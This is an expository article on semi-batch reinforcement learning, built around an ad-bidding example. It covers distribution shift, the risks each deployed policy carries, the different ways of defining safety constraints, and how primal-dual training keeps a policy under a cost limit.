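# Semi-batch reinforcement learning and the safety of each deployed policy

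## The collect-then-update loop, between online and offline learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by acting and learning from the results. Semi-batch reinforcement learning does this in rounds. In each round, the program follows a fixed decision rule in the real environment for a long stretch, say a week, and collects a large batch of records. Training then improves the rule using those records, without further interaction with the environment, and the program uses the improved rule to collect the next batch.

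Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the collect-then-update loop as a compromise between online training, where the policy changes while it acts, and offline training, where the learner can use only existing data. They add that because nobody adjusts the policy during a round, it must already be acceptably safe when it is deployed.

### The vocabulary, with one example

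Take an advertising platform that bids for slots on behalf of its advertisers. A user opens a page, a slot comes up for auction, and the platform's software names a price. Every Monday the engineers replace the bidding rule with a newer one. (Wu and colleagues worked with a platform of roughly this kind. The details here are simplified.)

The *state* is the information the software has when it chooses a bid: the hour, the advertiser's remaining budget, and recent prices. The *action* is the bid. The *reward* is a number that scores the immediate result, here the payment if the bid wins. The *policy*, written π(a|s), is the bidding rule, which gives the probability of each action a in each state s.

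A *Markov decision process* represents all this as a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ), where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of possible actions, P gives the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, r is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. This is an idealisation for most real systems. For example, *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) points out that a system dealing with people does not observe their mental state.

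A high bid at nine in the morning may bring in a good payment and leave nothing to spend in the evening. So the quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The *value function* Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. It obeys a relation on which much of the field rests:

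$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\right], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')$$

The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so an algorithm can estimate long-run value from single steps. Each record in the dataset is one such step (s, a, r, s′), containing the state, the bid, the payment, and the state that followed.

The record does not contain a′, the next action in the formula. The policy being trained supplies it, and that policy may differ from the one that generated the records. The policy that acts in the environment and generates the data is called the *behaviour policy*, and the one being trained is called the *target policy*.

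An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from records collected by the current version of its policy and discards them after each update, while an *off-policy* algorithm keeps learning from old records. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, stress that this distinction is separate from the one between online and offline learning. Most off-policy algorithms are online in practice because they send a new policy into the environment after nearly every update.

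### The loop

Let K be the number of deployments and N the number of records from each.

```
D   <- records left by whatever ran the system before (possibly none)
π_1 <- train(D), or the policy already in use

for k = 1, ..., K:
    deploy π_k, and leave it unchanged until it has produced N records
    add those N records to D
    π_(k+1) <- train(D)        # offline: no contact with the environment
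```

An unchanged bidding policy keeps the same mapping from states to bids all week, even if it performs badly on Tuesday. It still bids less when the budget runs low, because the budget is part of the state.

The first line covers two different starting points. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues start from the logs of the controller a working business already has, perhaps a human operator or an older program. They emphasize the performance of the first trained policy, since a system's owners usually won't deploy a policy that performs below a set minimum. Matsushima and colleagues start from a random policy, which is harmless in a simulator but on an advertising platform would mean spending advertisers' money on random bids for a week.

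The pseudocode pools the records from every batch. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues train on only the latest batch in their loop, but note in a footnote that any mix of earlier experience can be used. Older records cover more kinds of situations, but they come from policies, and perhaps prices, that are no longer in use. Training on only the newest batch is still off-policy, because after the first training step the target policy differs from the policy that collected the batch.

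Most of the difficulty is in the last line of the loop, where training may run for hours or days and change the policy a great deal without a single new observation. The new policy is then checked before the next deployment. Matsushima and colleagues consider this validation necessary for every policy, because methods for safe reinforcement learning often lose their guarantees when used with neural networks and stochastic optimisation.

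The batch size N is large. On the platform that Wu and colleagues used, one week under one policy produced 51.2 million bidding records. N can also vary between rounds. *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) makes the size of each batch depend on how earlier users fared, since people who have had a bad experience may not come back. In its simplified model, each user brings a random number of users into the next round. If the policy on which the process settles brings in fewer than one on average, the pool dies out with probability one. If it brings in more than one, the pool either grows geometrically or dies out through early bad luck. A bad policy in such a system therefore harms the people it serves and also reduces the data from which the next policy has to learn.

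### How often the policy changes

Reinforcement learning algorithms are usually judged by sample efficiency, the total number of records they need, which is K × N in the loop above. Matsushima and colleagues proposed counting K by itself and called this measure *deployment efficiency*. Algorithms that need the same number of records can differ greatly in K. A million records may come from a million policies that each take one step, or from five policies that each take 200,000 steps.

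Pure offline learning sits at K = 1 on this scale, because all its data comes from a single past deployment of some policy. Standard online algorithms sit at the other end. SAC (soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm) changes its policy after every record, which Matsushima and colleagues count as between 100,000 and 1 million deployments on the usual simulated robot tasks. (Their range varies within the paper, but 100,000 is the lowest figure they give.) ME-TRPO, an algorithm that trains inside a learned simulator, needs 100 to 300, which they still regard as high for practical use. Semi-batch learning covers the region from a handful of deployments to some dozens, such as the 52 in a year of weekly updates.

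Successive SAC policies differ by one small training step, so a hundred thousand "deployments" are not equivalent to a hundred thousand separate releases, and changing the policy in a simulator takes no extra work. The number of deployments is informative when each change of policy requires a fixed amount of work, such as a review or a software rollout.

| | Offline | Semi-batch | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
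| When the acting policy may change | Never during learning | Between deployments | After every step or short run of steps |
| Who gathers the data | An earlier policy or a human operator | The latest released policy, held fixed | The policy under training, as it changes |
| When learning can correct an error | Not from its own results, since it gathers none | At the next deployment, after up to N records | At the next update, once the result is visible |

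The bottom row covers only correction by learning. An operator can also pull a bad policy on Wednesday and restore the old one. That limits the damage and ends the round early, but getting a better policy still requires training one.

### Names, and things with similar names

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note that "batch" can refer either to learning from one fixed dataset or to a method that uses a batch, updates, and then obtains a different batch. They credit a 2012 chapter by Lange, Gabel and Riedmiller, *Batch Reinforcement Learning*, with the qualifiers "pure" and "growing" to distinguish the two, but use "offline" instead. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still warns of this ambiguity.

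The term "semi-batch" is older than that chapter, but it did not originally mean this loop. Matsushima and colleagues trace the idea to the 2012 chapter and to a mid-1990s paper by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*. In that paper, semi-batch refers to a variant of Q-learning (a classic off-policy algorithm) that accumulates changes to the value function for M steps and then applies them together. Singh and his co-authors use it in a convergence proof, showing first that this version converges and then that its difference from the ordinary step-by-step version vanishes in the limit. When they apply the theorem to Q-learning, a single exploratory policy chooses every action, so no improved policy is ever used to collect data.

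Wang and Dietterich's *Stabilizing Value Function Approximation with the BFBP Algorithm* (2001) is closer in substance, though it calls the loop "incremental-batch". Its algorithm alternates between exploring and fitting a value function to the best paths found so far. Matsushima and colleagues (2020) use "semi-batch" in its present sense, a large batch from one policy followed by many updates, and Wu and colleagues (2024) cite them for it. Laroche and Tachet des Combes call the same loop "multi-batch" and give "growing batch" as a synonym. Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna call it "iterative batch" in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (2024). They work at Siemens on industrial control, where learning and deployment can alternate many times over the life of one machine.

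A *mini-batch* is the small random sample of records used for each update to a neural network's parameters, and is different from the batch in "semi-batch". All of these updates happen inside the single line `train(D)`. With mini-batches of 256 records, one pass over a week of 51.2 million records takes 200,000 updates, and the policy running on the platform stays the same throughout. Online algorithms use mini-batches too, so you can't tell how often the acting policy changes from whether an algorithm uses them.

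The semi-batch loop is easy to confuse with offline pre-training followed by online fine-tuning, because in both a policy learns from stored data before it acts in the environment. During online fine-tuning, however, the policy changes with each new record, so K is again large. A review before release covers only the starting policy, not the ones that replace it. In the semi-batch loop, someone can inspect every policy before it acts.

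*Collect & Infer* (Riedmiller, Springenberg and colleagues, 2021) offers a framework that covers all these cases. It splits reinforcement learning into one process that gathers data and another that learns from the stored data. The two can run separately or at the same time, and running them at the same time comes close to online learning. Unlike the semi-batch loop, the proposal does not aim for good task performance during data collection, and it evaluates the policy in a later phase. A platform whose policy gathers data by serving customers has no such later phase, because collecting data is also how it does business.

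### Distribution shift

A policy trained on stored records will, once deployed, take actions and encounter situations that differ from those in the records. This difference, called *distribution shift*, is the main technical reason a new policy can perform far worse than expected from its training.

Suppose that last month's policy bid between $0.80 and $1.20 every evening, and that within this range higher bids did better. A value function fitted to those records slopes upward, and it extends that slope to a bid of $3, where there are no records to correct the estimate. Training selects actions with high estimated values, so it favors actions whose values are overestimated. The inflated value of bidding $3 in the evening then raises the estimates for the afternoon and the morning through the term Q(s′, a′) in the formula above. The error persists in offline training because the learner can't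 bid $3 once or twice and learn from the disappointing result, as an online learner would.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. They found that DQN and DDPG, two standard off-policy algorithms, cannot learn from a fixed batch unless its data correlate with what the current policy would produce, even though off-policy algorithms are meant to learn from other policies' data. Siegel, Springenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Keep Doing What Worked*, report that naively applying such methods to stored data can yield policies that do much worse than the policy that generated the data.

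Unfamiliar actions then lead to unfamiliar states. A policy that bids $3 empties the budget by noon, and the records contain no afternoons with an empty budget. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats generalising to new states as the main bottleneck for current offline methods.

There is a formula for how much can go wrong, at least for methods that learn a simulator from the records and train the policy inside it. Matsushima and colleagues take it from earlier work by Janner and co-authors. With its terms collected, it reads:

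$$\eta \ge \hat\eta - L, \qquad L = 2H^2\, r_{max}\,(2\epsilon_\pi + \gamma\,\epsilon_m)$$

Here η is the policy's true expected return, η̂ is its return in the simulator, and L is the most by which η̂ can exceed η. H is the planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99. The term ε_m measures the simulator's error on data from the behaviour policy, r_max is the largest possible reward, and ε_π is the greatest distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the action probabilities of the behaviour policy and the target policy in any state. If training raises the simulated return by more than L, the true return must also have improved.

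If γ = 0.99, the simulator has no error on the old data, and the two policies differ by one percentage point (ε_π = 0.01), then L is 400 r_max. No policy can earn more than 100 r_max, so the guarantee is empty. It becomes informative only when ε_π falls below about a quarter of a percentage point, and a useful weekly update is unlikely to be that small. The formula still shows that the possible loss grows in proportion to the distance between the policies, and roughly with the square of the planning horizon.

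Repeated deployment helps correct the policy's value estimates. After a week of $3 bids, the dataset contains those bids and their results, so the next round of training will estimate their value about right. Repeated deployment also lets the policy change in stages. Each new version has to stay near the most recent batch rather than the first, so ten modest steps can reach a policy that would have been reckless to adopt in one step.

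But the shift recurs in every round. Each call to `train(D)` produces another policy that differs from everything in D, and training again favors actions with high estimated values, now wherever D still has gaps. The correction for the $3 bids arrived only after a week of $3 bids. Very careful policies have this problem too, because when a live system has to limit its exploration, its logs may cover very little of the state space, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note. Prices and customers also change in the meantime.

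There is also direct evidence that repeating the loop is not enough by itself. Matsushima and colleagues reran two existing offline algorithms after each of five to ten deployments, starting from a random policy. The algorithms often made hardly any progress, whereas the team's own BREMEN, built to keep each new policy close to the last, learned the tasks. These experiments used simulated robots, and a platform that starts from a decent existing policy has an easier job than one that starts from a random policy.

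### Why practitioners accept the delay

When a policy is learned in rounds, a mistake stays in place until the next update, which may be a week away. Laroche and Tachet des Combes point out that online learning can fix bad intermediate policies promptly, so it does not suffer from them. The reasons for learning in rounds anyway are mostly practical.

Some systems cannot be updated often. A service that runs on many separate devices, with limited bandwidth and memory, must wait for a rollout to get a new policy, and Laroche and Tachet des Combes regard this as the normal condition of real applications. They add that recomputing a whole policy at every step would take too much computation, so online algorithms make only small adjustments and learn less from each record. Training between rounds can run longer and go over the full dataset repeatedly.

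Slow outcomes further weaken the case for online learning. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention online advertising and drug therapies as fields where the rewards to be optimised may arrive months later. If a treatment takes three months to show results, a policy that updates daily has almost no new evidence to use, so updating often does little to fix mistakes sooner. Laroche and Tachet des Combes list pharmaceutical treatment, crop management and dialogue systems among the natural applications of the collect-then-update loop.

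Physical equipment constrains the loop because it may be slow, fragile or expensive to run. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that there is often only one machine, so nobody can try out a thousand variants in parallel. Najib and colleagues give industrial control as a typical case of high risk and high cost. There, each round takes almost no extra work, because the plant runs under some policy anyway and produces new records as it runs.

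Weekly updates also leave time for review. Engineers can test each of 52 policies a year against logged data, show it to whoever is responsible for the system, and reject it, which they could not do with 100,000. Of the reasons for updating in batches, this one bears most directly on safety, but it is also the most conditional, because a week's pause before release protects people only if the test can distinguish a bad policy from a good one. The candidates that have changed the most are the hardest to check because, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe, estimating a policy's performance from another policy's records gets harder as the two diverge.

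## Why a deployed policy must be safe from the start, and what "safe" can mean

The review before release needs a standard for judging each candidate policy. Wu and colleagues ask for "a certain level of safety", which leaves open how high the level should be and what it should measure. Showing why a standard is needed is simpler and mostly requires arithmetic.

### Exposure over a whole batch

Call one complete run of the task an *episode*: one day of bidding for one advertiser, say, or one course of treatment for one patient. A policy that goes out on Monday handles all N episodes of its round. Suppose that each episode causes harm with probability p, and that the owner of the system tolerates a rate of at most p_max. If nothing changes the policy before the round ends, the expected number of harmful episodes above the tolerated number is

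$$\text{excess harm} = N\,(p - p_{max})$$

In a round of 10 million episodes, a 1% limit allows 100,000 harmful episodes, but a policy with a true rate of 1.2% would cause 120,000. A small trial would probably miss the difference of two in a thousand that leads to those 20,000 extra harmful episodes. If someone stopped the learner after 100,000 episodes, the same policy would cause 200 extra.

The factor of 100 between the two figures applies to a single mistake. An online learner that deploys a hundred equally bad policies in a row also causes 20,000 cases of damage. So the figures imply that each bad release does more damage in semi-batch learning, not that semi-batch learning is more dangerous overall.

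Semi-batch learning makes safety easier in one way, because only the K deployed policies have to be safe. The thousands of intermediate versions inside `train(D)` never act in the environment, so they don't have to be. An online learner acts with every version of its policy, so every version has to be safe. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the usual algorithms for learning under a safety constraint generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning.

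The first of those K policies is a special problem because no earlier round has supplied data about it. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) assume in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* that the learner starts with a known policy that meets the limit with some margin. They point out that without such a policy, deploying arbitrary ones risks breaking the limit. A business that already runs on an acceptable policy has this starting point, but a new service may not.

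### Users who do not come back

Harm to users can also shrink the next batch. In the multi-batch model of Laroche and Tachet des Combes, each user supplies one episode, and the number of users who enrol in a round depends on how earlier users fared.

Let n_k be the number of users in round k, and g_k the average number that each of them brings into the following round. (A user who returns alone counts as one.) Then

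$$n_k = n_0 \times g_0 \times g_1 \times \dots \times g_{k-1}$$

Starting from 1,000 users, a steady average of 0.95 leaves about 358 users after 20 rounds, while an average of 1.05 gives about 2,653. Over the first 20 batches, the shrinking service collects about 12,800 episodes and the growing one about 33,100. However long the shrinking service runs, its expected total will never exceed about 20,000 episodes.

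Laroche and Tachet des Combes prove that the long-run outcome depends on how many new users each user brings on average under the policy to which the process converges. If the average is one or less, the user base eventually dies out, unless every user always brings exactly one new user. If the average is above one, the user base may grow geometrically, but it can still die out.

Suppose each user brings either two users, with probability 0.525, or none, for an average of 1.05. Under the standard theory of branching processes, the chance that a single user's line eventually dies out is 0.475/0.525, or about 90%. A service that starts with 10 such users therefore fails about 37% of the time, while with 1,000 users the risk is negligible. Laroche and Tachet des Combes give a lower bound on the chance of growth, which they say is not tight. In this example, their bound is below zero even for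 1,000 users, so it carries no information.

A bad early round can therefore shut down a small service, while a large one mainly loses the time it takes to recover. If one poor policy halves the number of users, the service needs just over 14 rounds of 5% growth to return to its previous size.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- Each user's enrolment is an independent draw that depends only on that user's latest experience, with a distribution that doesn't change over time and a fixed maximum.
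- Similar policies produce similar enrolment.
- The sequence of policies settles down to some limit, which may be a good policy or a poor one.

The first assumption is the most restrictive. It excludes a service's general reputation, and it lets the number of users grow without limit, although a real market has only so many people. Laroche and Tachet des Combes list such complications and acknowledge that failure can attract users. Their example is Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, which drew attention because its failures were entertaining. The paper is an extended abstract that omits the proofs, and it does not fit the model to data from any service.

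People can also leave partway through an episode. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a treatment in several stages, where a patient who gets no benefit from one stage may refuse the next. The later stages then have too little data, which makes it hard to learn a policy for them.

Enrolment is still a poor proxy for safety. In the model, a policy with negative average performance can still bring in more than one user for each existing user, so the total loss grows geometrically with the number of users. Departures are a sign only of harm that users notice and can avoid by leaving.

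### Monitoring, rollback and the cost of caution

An engineer might object that a policy need not be safe from the start if someone monitors the harm rate and restores the old policy when it rises. This works well in the example with the 1% limit. After 100,000 episodes, or 1% of the round, the monitor shows about 1,200 harmful cases where the limit allows 1,000. Chance alone would typically move that count by only about 32, so the excess is unmistakable. The formula should then use M, the number of episodes that pass before somebody notices the problem and withdraws the policy, instead of N. Releasing the policy to a small share of users first makes M smaller still.

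But M isn't always small. A service spread over many devices is as slow to roll back as to update, and some outcomes come very late. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) note in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that outcomes in crop management or clinical tests may take several years, and by then the whole round is over, and perhaps several more.

Rare harm can also go unnoticed for many episodes. If the limit is one serious accident per million episodes and the policy's true rate is three per million, there is a 74% chance of seeing no accident in the first 100,000 episodes. Strong evidence of a problem takes about 3 million episodes, and by then the policy has caused about nine accidents, when the limit allows three. Rollback restores the earlier policy, but it does nothing for the people already hurt and may not restore the situation the policy was in.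 *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) notes that a system often cannot recover on its own after a catastrophic action, although conventional algorithms assume that it can always return to any state.

The safety requirement before release should be more or less strict depending on how fast harm shows up, how quickly the owner can act, and whether the damage is reversible. A bidding rule with an hourly dashboard needs a less strict requirement than a drug-dosing rule.

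Laroche and Tachet des Combes explain why bad policies are dangerous, but they also warn that safety can be counterproductive because it discourages exploration. They consider the study of a single batch short-sighted because it accounts for the safety and expected performance of the next policy but not for what that policy will contribute to later batches. For example, a bidding policy that always stays between $0.80 and $1.20 is easy to approve every Monday, but after a year nobody knows what a bid of $1.50 would have earned.

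In their model, keeping the current policy can be riskier than trying a new one. If the current policy brings in 0.95 users per user, the service will certainly run out of users if it keeps that policy, so it has to try something else to survive. If the policy brings in 1.05 and there are still few users, a failed experiment could end a service that would otherwise have grown. They suggest estimating enrolment from past rounds before deciding how much risk to take, and running a safe older policy alongside newer ones.

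### Limits on expected cost

All this speaks for a threshold rather than for maximum safety. The most common way to write one down is the *constrained Markov decision process*, the tuple (S, A, P, r, c, γ, d). It adds two elements to the ordinary kind. The cost function c(s, a), which is never negative, counts harm separately from reward, and d is the largest expected total cost allowed. With J(π) for the expected return of policy π, the problem is

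$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

If c is 1 once in each harmful episode and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1, then the 1% limit from the earlier example is d = 0.01.

Wachi and colleagues say this form is popular partly because it is mathematically convenient. Cost adds up over time as reward does, so an algorithm can estimate it with the same kind of value function. Many training algorithms also rely on the fact that a weighted sum of reward and cost is itself an ordinary reward.

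Discounting can give later injuries too little weight. With γ = 0.99, an injury at step 200 counts for 13% of an injury at the first step, which is odd, though the same discounting is defensible for revenue. Wachi and colleagues give the cost its own discount factor, separate from the reward's. Mestres and colleagues allow γ = 1 for episodes of finite length, which removes the problem by weighting every step equally.

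A more basic limitation is that an expectation doesn't show how harm is spread over episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a small decision problem in which going left earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, while going right does neither. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode has exactly 5 units of damage. If *expected* damage may not exceed 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 units of damage per episode, but under the second, a sixth of episodes have no damage, about a third have more than 5 units, and about 2.6% have 20 or more.

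An expectation also doesn't show who bears the harm. Suppose 2% of the advertisers on the bidding platform are small shops, and a new policy harms 30% of their episodes but only 0.2% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 0.8%, which is below the 1% limit. A separate limit for the shops would catch this, and the framework allows any number of costs and thresholds. On the platform that Wu and colleagues used, each advertiser had its own target for return on investment. However, someone has to identify a group beforehand to set a limit for it.

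### Comparisons with the policy in use

Choosing d can be awkward. How many overspent budgets are acceptable? An owner who can't answer may still be able to say that the new policy must not be worse than the old one. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes start from a requirement of this type. Where π_b is the baseline policy and D the data,

$$\Pr\big(\, J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta \;\big|\; D \,\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

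Here ζ is a small permitted shortfall, which may be zero. The probability is over the possible environments that are consistent with the data, not over episodes, and it doesn't mean that 95% of users will do at least as well as before. The new policy either is or isn't at least as good as the baseline, up to ζ, and δ is how much doubt about this the owner accepts. A better policy can therefore fail the test for lack of evidence.

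The risk of releasing a worse policy adds up over repeated releases. With δ = 0.05 and 52 releases a year, the requirement allows an average of 2.6 releases that are worse than the policy they replaced. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in the year can be as high as 93%. An owner who wants 95% confidence that no release in the year is worse than the policy it replaces needs a δ of about 0.001 for each release, which requires far more data or far smaller changes.

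Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that "safety" is an overloaded term and use it to mean only protection against the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Their requirement concerns return, so a policy that achieves a higher return by hurting more people meets it unless the reward penalizes that harm. The requirement also assumes that the baseline policy is acceptable, which it may not be.

Huang and colleagues put the comparison between successive rounds:

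$$J(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J(\pi_k) - \varepsilon$$

The return in each round may fall at most ε below that of the previous round. Forbidding any decline would be preferable, but to discover something, a policy must visit unfamiliar states with substantial probability, and that usually lowers its return. The tolerance ε leaves room for this exploration, which a learner can do, for example, by mixing a cautious policy with a more adventurous one.

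Each new policy is compared with the one it replaces, so small permitted declines can add up. If the return starts at 100 and ε is 0.5, 51 updates in a row can lower it to 74.5 without a violation at any step. Huang and colleagues separately require the final policy to be near-optimal with high probability, which rules out a permanent decline but not a long temporary one. An owner could prevent that by also comparing every candidate with a fixed older policy.

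### Limits on every episode and every state

Some harms don't average out. Nobody would accept a surgical robot because its gentle operations compensate for its rough ones. For such cases, Wachi and colleagues describe a requirement that the total cost stay within a limit ξ in every episode, with probability one:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi\Big] = 1$$

A limit on the maximum cost of an episode also limits the expected cost to the same value, since an average cannot exceed the maximum. A limit on the expected cost constrains individual episodes only weakly. If costs are never negative and average at most 1, at most one episode in ten can have a cost of 10 or more, and no tighter bound follows.

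A softer version limits the share of bad episodes. Mestres and colleagues define it for a set C of safe states: the policy must stay inside C for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a natural way to write "the drone may collide in at most 1% of flights", and here, unlike in the comparison with the baseline, the probability does refer to episodes. It is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost, but the two are related. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality

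$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

so keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below 0.01 is enough to keep 99% of episodes entirely safe. It can be far stricter than necessary. If half a percent of flights go wrong and each of those has 100 unsafe steps, the share of bad flights is 0.5% while the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, fifty times the limit.

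The names in this area can be misleading. Kitamura and colleagues use "episode-wise" safety to mean that the policy used in each episode satisfies a limit on its *expected* total, so an unlucky episode may still exceed the limit. A "state constraint" in the survey by Wachi and colleagues limits the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states, so it also permits some visits.

The strictest common form allows no excess at any moment. At every step t,

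$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big[\, c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi_t \,\big] = 1$$

The limit ξ_t on each step may stay constant or vary over time, as the speed limit does along a road. Limiting each step can forbid too much. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which can safely use a lot of energy in a short burst as long as its battery doesn't run out. A per-step limit rules out the burst, even though only the total energy use matters.

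Checking only the present state can reveal a danger too late. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, distinguish the *safe set*, the states that violate no constraint now, from the *feasible set*, the states from which the policy will never violate one. For example, a car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs about 33 metres to stop. If a wall is 30 metres ahead, the car is in the safe set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the feasible set because it will certainly crash. A check of the present state would not detect a violation until the car hit the wall.

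Hao and colleagues call a policy feasible if its feasible set contains at least one state. This definition is too weak for a release decision, because it would include a driving policy that is safe when the car is parked but crashes from every ordinary starting position. The owner needs to know that the states in which the policy will start belong to the set.

No amount of data can establish that a policy is safe with probability exactly one. Ten million episodes without a violation are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of about 3 in 10 million. A guarantee for every episode or every state has to come from knowledge of how the system works, such as the braking distance above, or from a hard limit built around the policy. A bidding platform can enforce such a limit with a few lines of code that reject any bid above a ceiling, but the knowledge of the patient's body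 needed to guarantee a treatment policy's safety may not exist.

### Four policies under five requirements

A numerical example shows the differences. An episode is one advertiser's 24-hour day. The reward is the advertiser's payment, and the cost is the platform's overspending, in dollars and without discounting. The current policy earns $100 a day and overspends by 3 cents every hour, or 72 cents a day. There are three candidates to replace it.

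Policy A overspends on only one day in a hundred, but on that day it overspends by $80 in a single hour. It earns $104, and based on the data, the probability that it earns at least as much as the current policy is 97%. Policy B overspends by 10 cents every hour. It earns $103, but it bids so differently from the current policy that this probability is only 90%. Policy C overspends by 90 cents in one hour of each day. It earns $99, and the probability is 20%.

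| Requirement | In use | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected overspend at most $1 a day | Pass ($0.72) | Pass ($0.80) | Fail ($2.40) | Pass ($0.90) |
| Return at least $100, with probability 95% | Pass | Pass (97%) | Fail (90%) | Fail (20%) |
| Return at most $2 below the last round's | Pass | Pass ($104) | Pass ($103) | Pass ($99) |
| Overspend at most $2 on every day | Pass | Fail ($80) | Fail ($2.40) | Pass ($0.90) |
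| Overspend at most $0.50 in every hour | Pass | Fail ($80) | Pass ($0.10) | Fail ($0.90) |

Policy A meets every requirement on averages, but over a round of 10 million advertiser-days it produces 100,000 days with an $80 overspend, each of which will probably draw a complaint. Its total overspend is $8 million, not much more than the current policy's $7.2 million. Policy B costs advertisers $24 million in amounts too small for any hourly limit to stop. Policy C has the mildest worst day of the three, but a rule about earnings with 95% confidence rejects it.

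Only the policy in use is safe under every definition. Releasing it again, however, gives the platform little new information about other ways of bidding, which is the problem that Laroche and Tachet des Combes foresaw.

Which requirement to choose depends on the harm. The platform can refund overspent money, so a limit on the expected total is reasonable, perhaps with a daily cap to stop A. For injuries, which a refund can't remedy, the limit on each episode matters more. An owner can impose several requirements at once, but will then reject more candidates.

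### Harm outside the signal

Every requirement in the table concerns overspending or payments. Suppose policy A reaches its $104 by winning more slots for misleading advertisements. The people who see them lose money and trust, but these losses don't enter the cost or lower the reward, so the platform could enforce all five limits perfectly and never detect the problem.

In the framework that Wu and colleagues use, the environment returns a reward and a cost after every action. On a real system, people have to decide what the cost includes and build a way to measure it. They can miss harm because it falls on someone outside the transaction, because it appears after the episode has ended, or because nobody thought of it. Training may make this worse. If the unmeasured harm happens to bring in payments, the algorithm will learn to cause more of it, since nothing in its objective penalizes it.

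Wachi and colleagues mention attempts to state constraints in formal logic or ordinary language instead of numbers. These can express rules that are hard to turn into a sum of costs, such as a ban on taking one particular action after another, but they still cover only what somebody wrote down. Comparing the new policy with the old one has a modest advantage here if it keeps the new policy close to familiar behaviour, which is less likely to produce a kind of harm that nobody has seen before. A requirement on return alone doesn't ensure that closeness.

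## Training a policy to stay under a cost limit

`train(D)` has to raise the return J(π) while keeping the expected total cost J_c(π) at or below the limit d. The usual approach is to penalize cost during training and adjust the weight of the penalty until the policy meets the limit.

### A price on cost

The *Lagrangian* puts return and cost into one score:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

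The multiplier λ acts as a price. Each unit of cost above d lowers the score by λ, and each unit below d raises it by λ. A *primal-dual* method looks for the policy that maximises L and the price that minimises it, by alternating between two updates:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy on the reward r − λc. This is ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Hold the policy fixed and set λ to max(0, λ + α(Ĵ_c − d)), where Ĵ_c is the policy's estimated cost and α is a small step size.

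Suppose a platform has two bidding policies to choose from, and the cost limit d is 26. The cautious policy returns 100 at a cost of 20, and the bold one returns 112 at a cost of 30. At λ = 1 the bold policy scores 112 − 30 = 82 and the cautious one scores 80 (leaving out λd, which is the same for both), so training chooses the bold policy. Its cost is 4 over the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1.2, the cautious policy scores higher, and because its cost is 6 under the limit, λ falls again. λ settles near 1.2, but training keeps switching between the two policies. Over many updates it chooses the bold policy 60% of the time, so the average cost is 26.

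That average doesn't help a platform that deploys one policy for a week. If training stops on the bold policy, the expected cost is 30 in every episode of the round. The platform could instead pick one of the two policies at random for each episode, with a 60% chance of the bold one. A neural network can also settle between two such extremes, but Wu and colleagues note that primal-dual training is often badly unstable in practice.

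The exact values of J and J_c are unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one neural network, the reward critic, estimates future reward and another, the cost critic, estimates future cost. The cost critic learns Q_c(s, a) from the same kind of recursion as before, with c in place of r.

A discounted critic doesn't estimate the total cost of an episode, so the limit needs converting too. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, use this formula for an episode of T steps:

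$$d = d_{episode}\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)}$$

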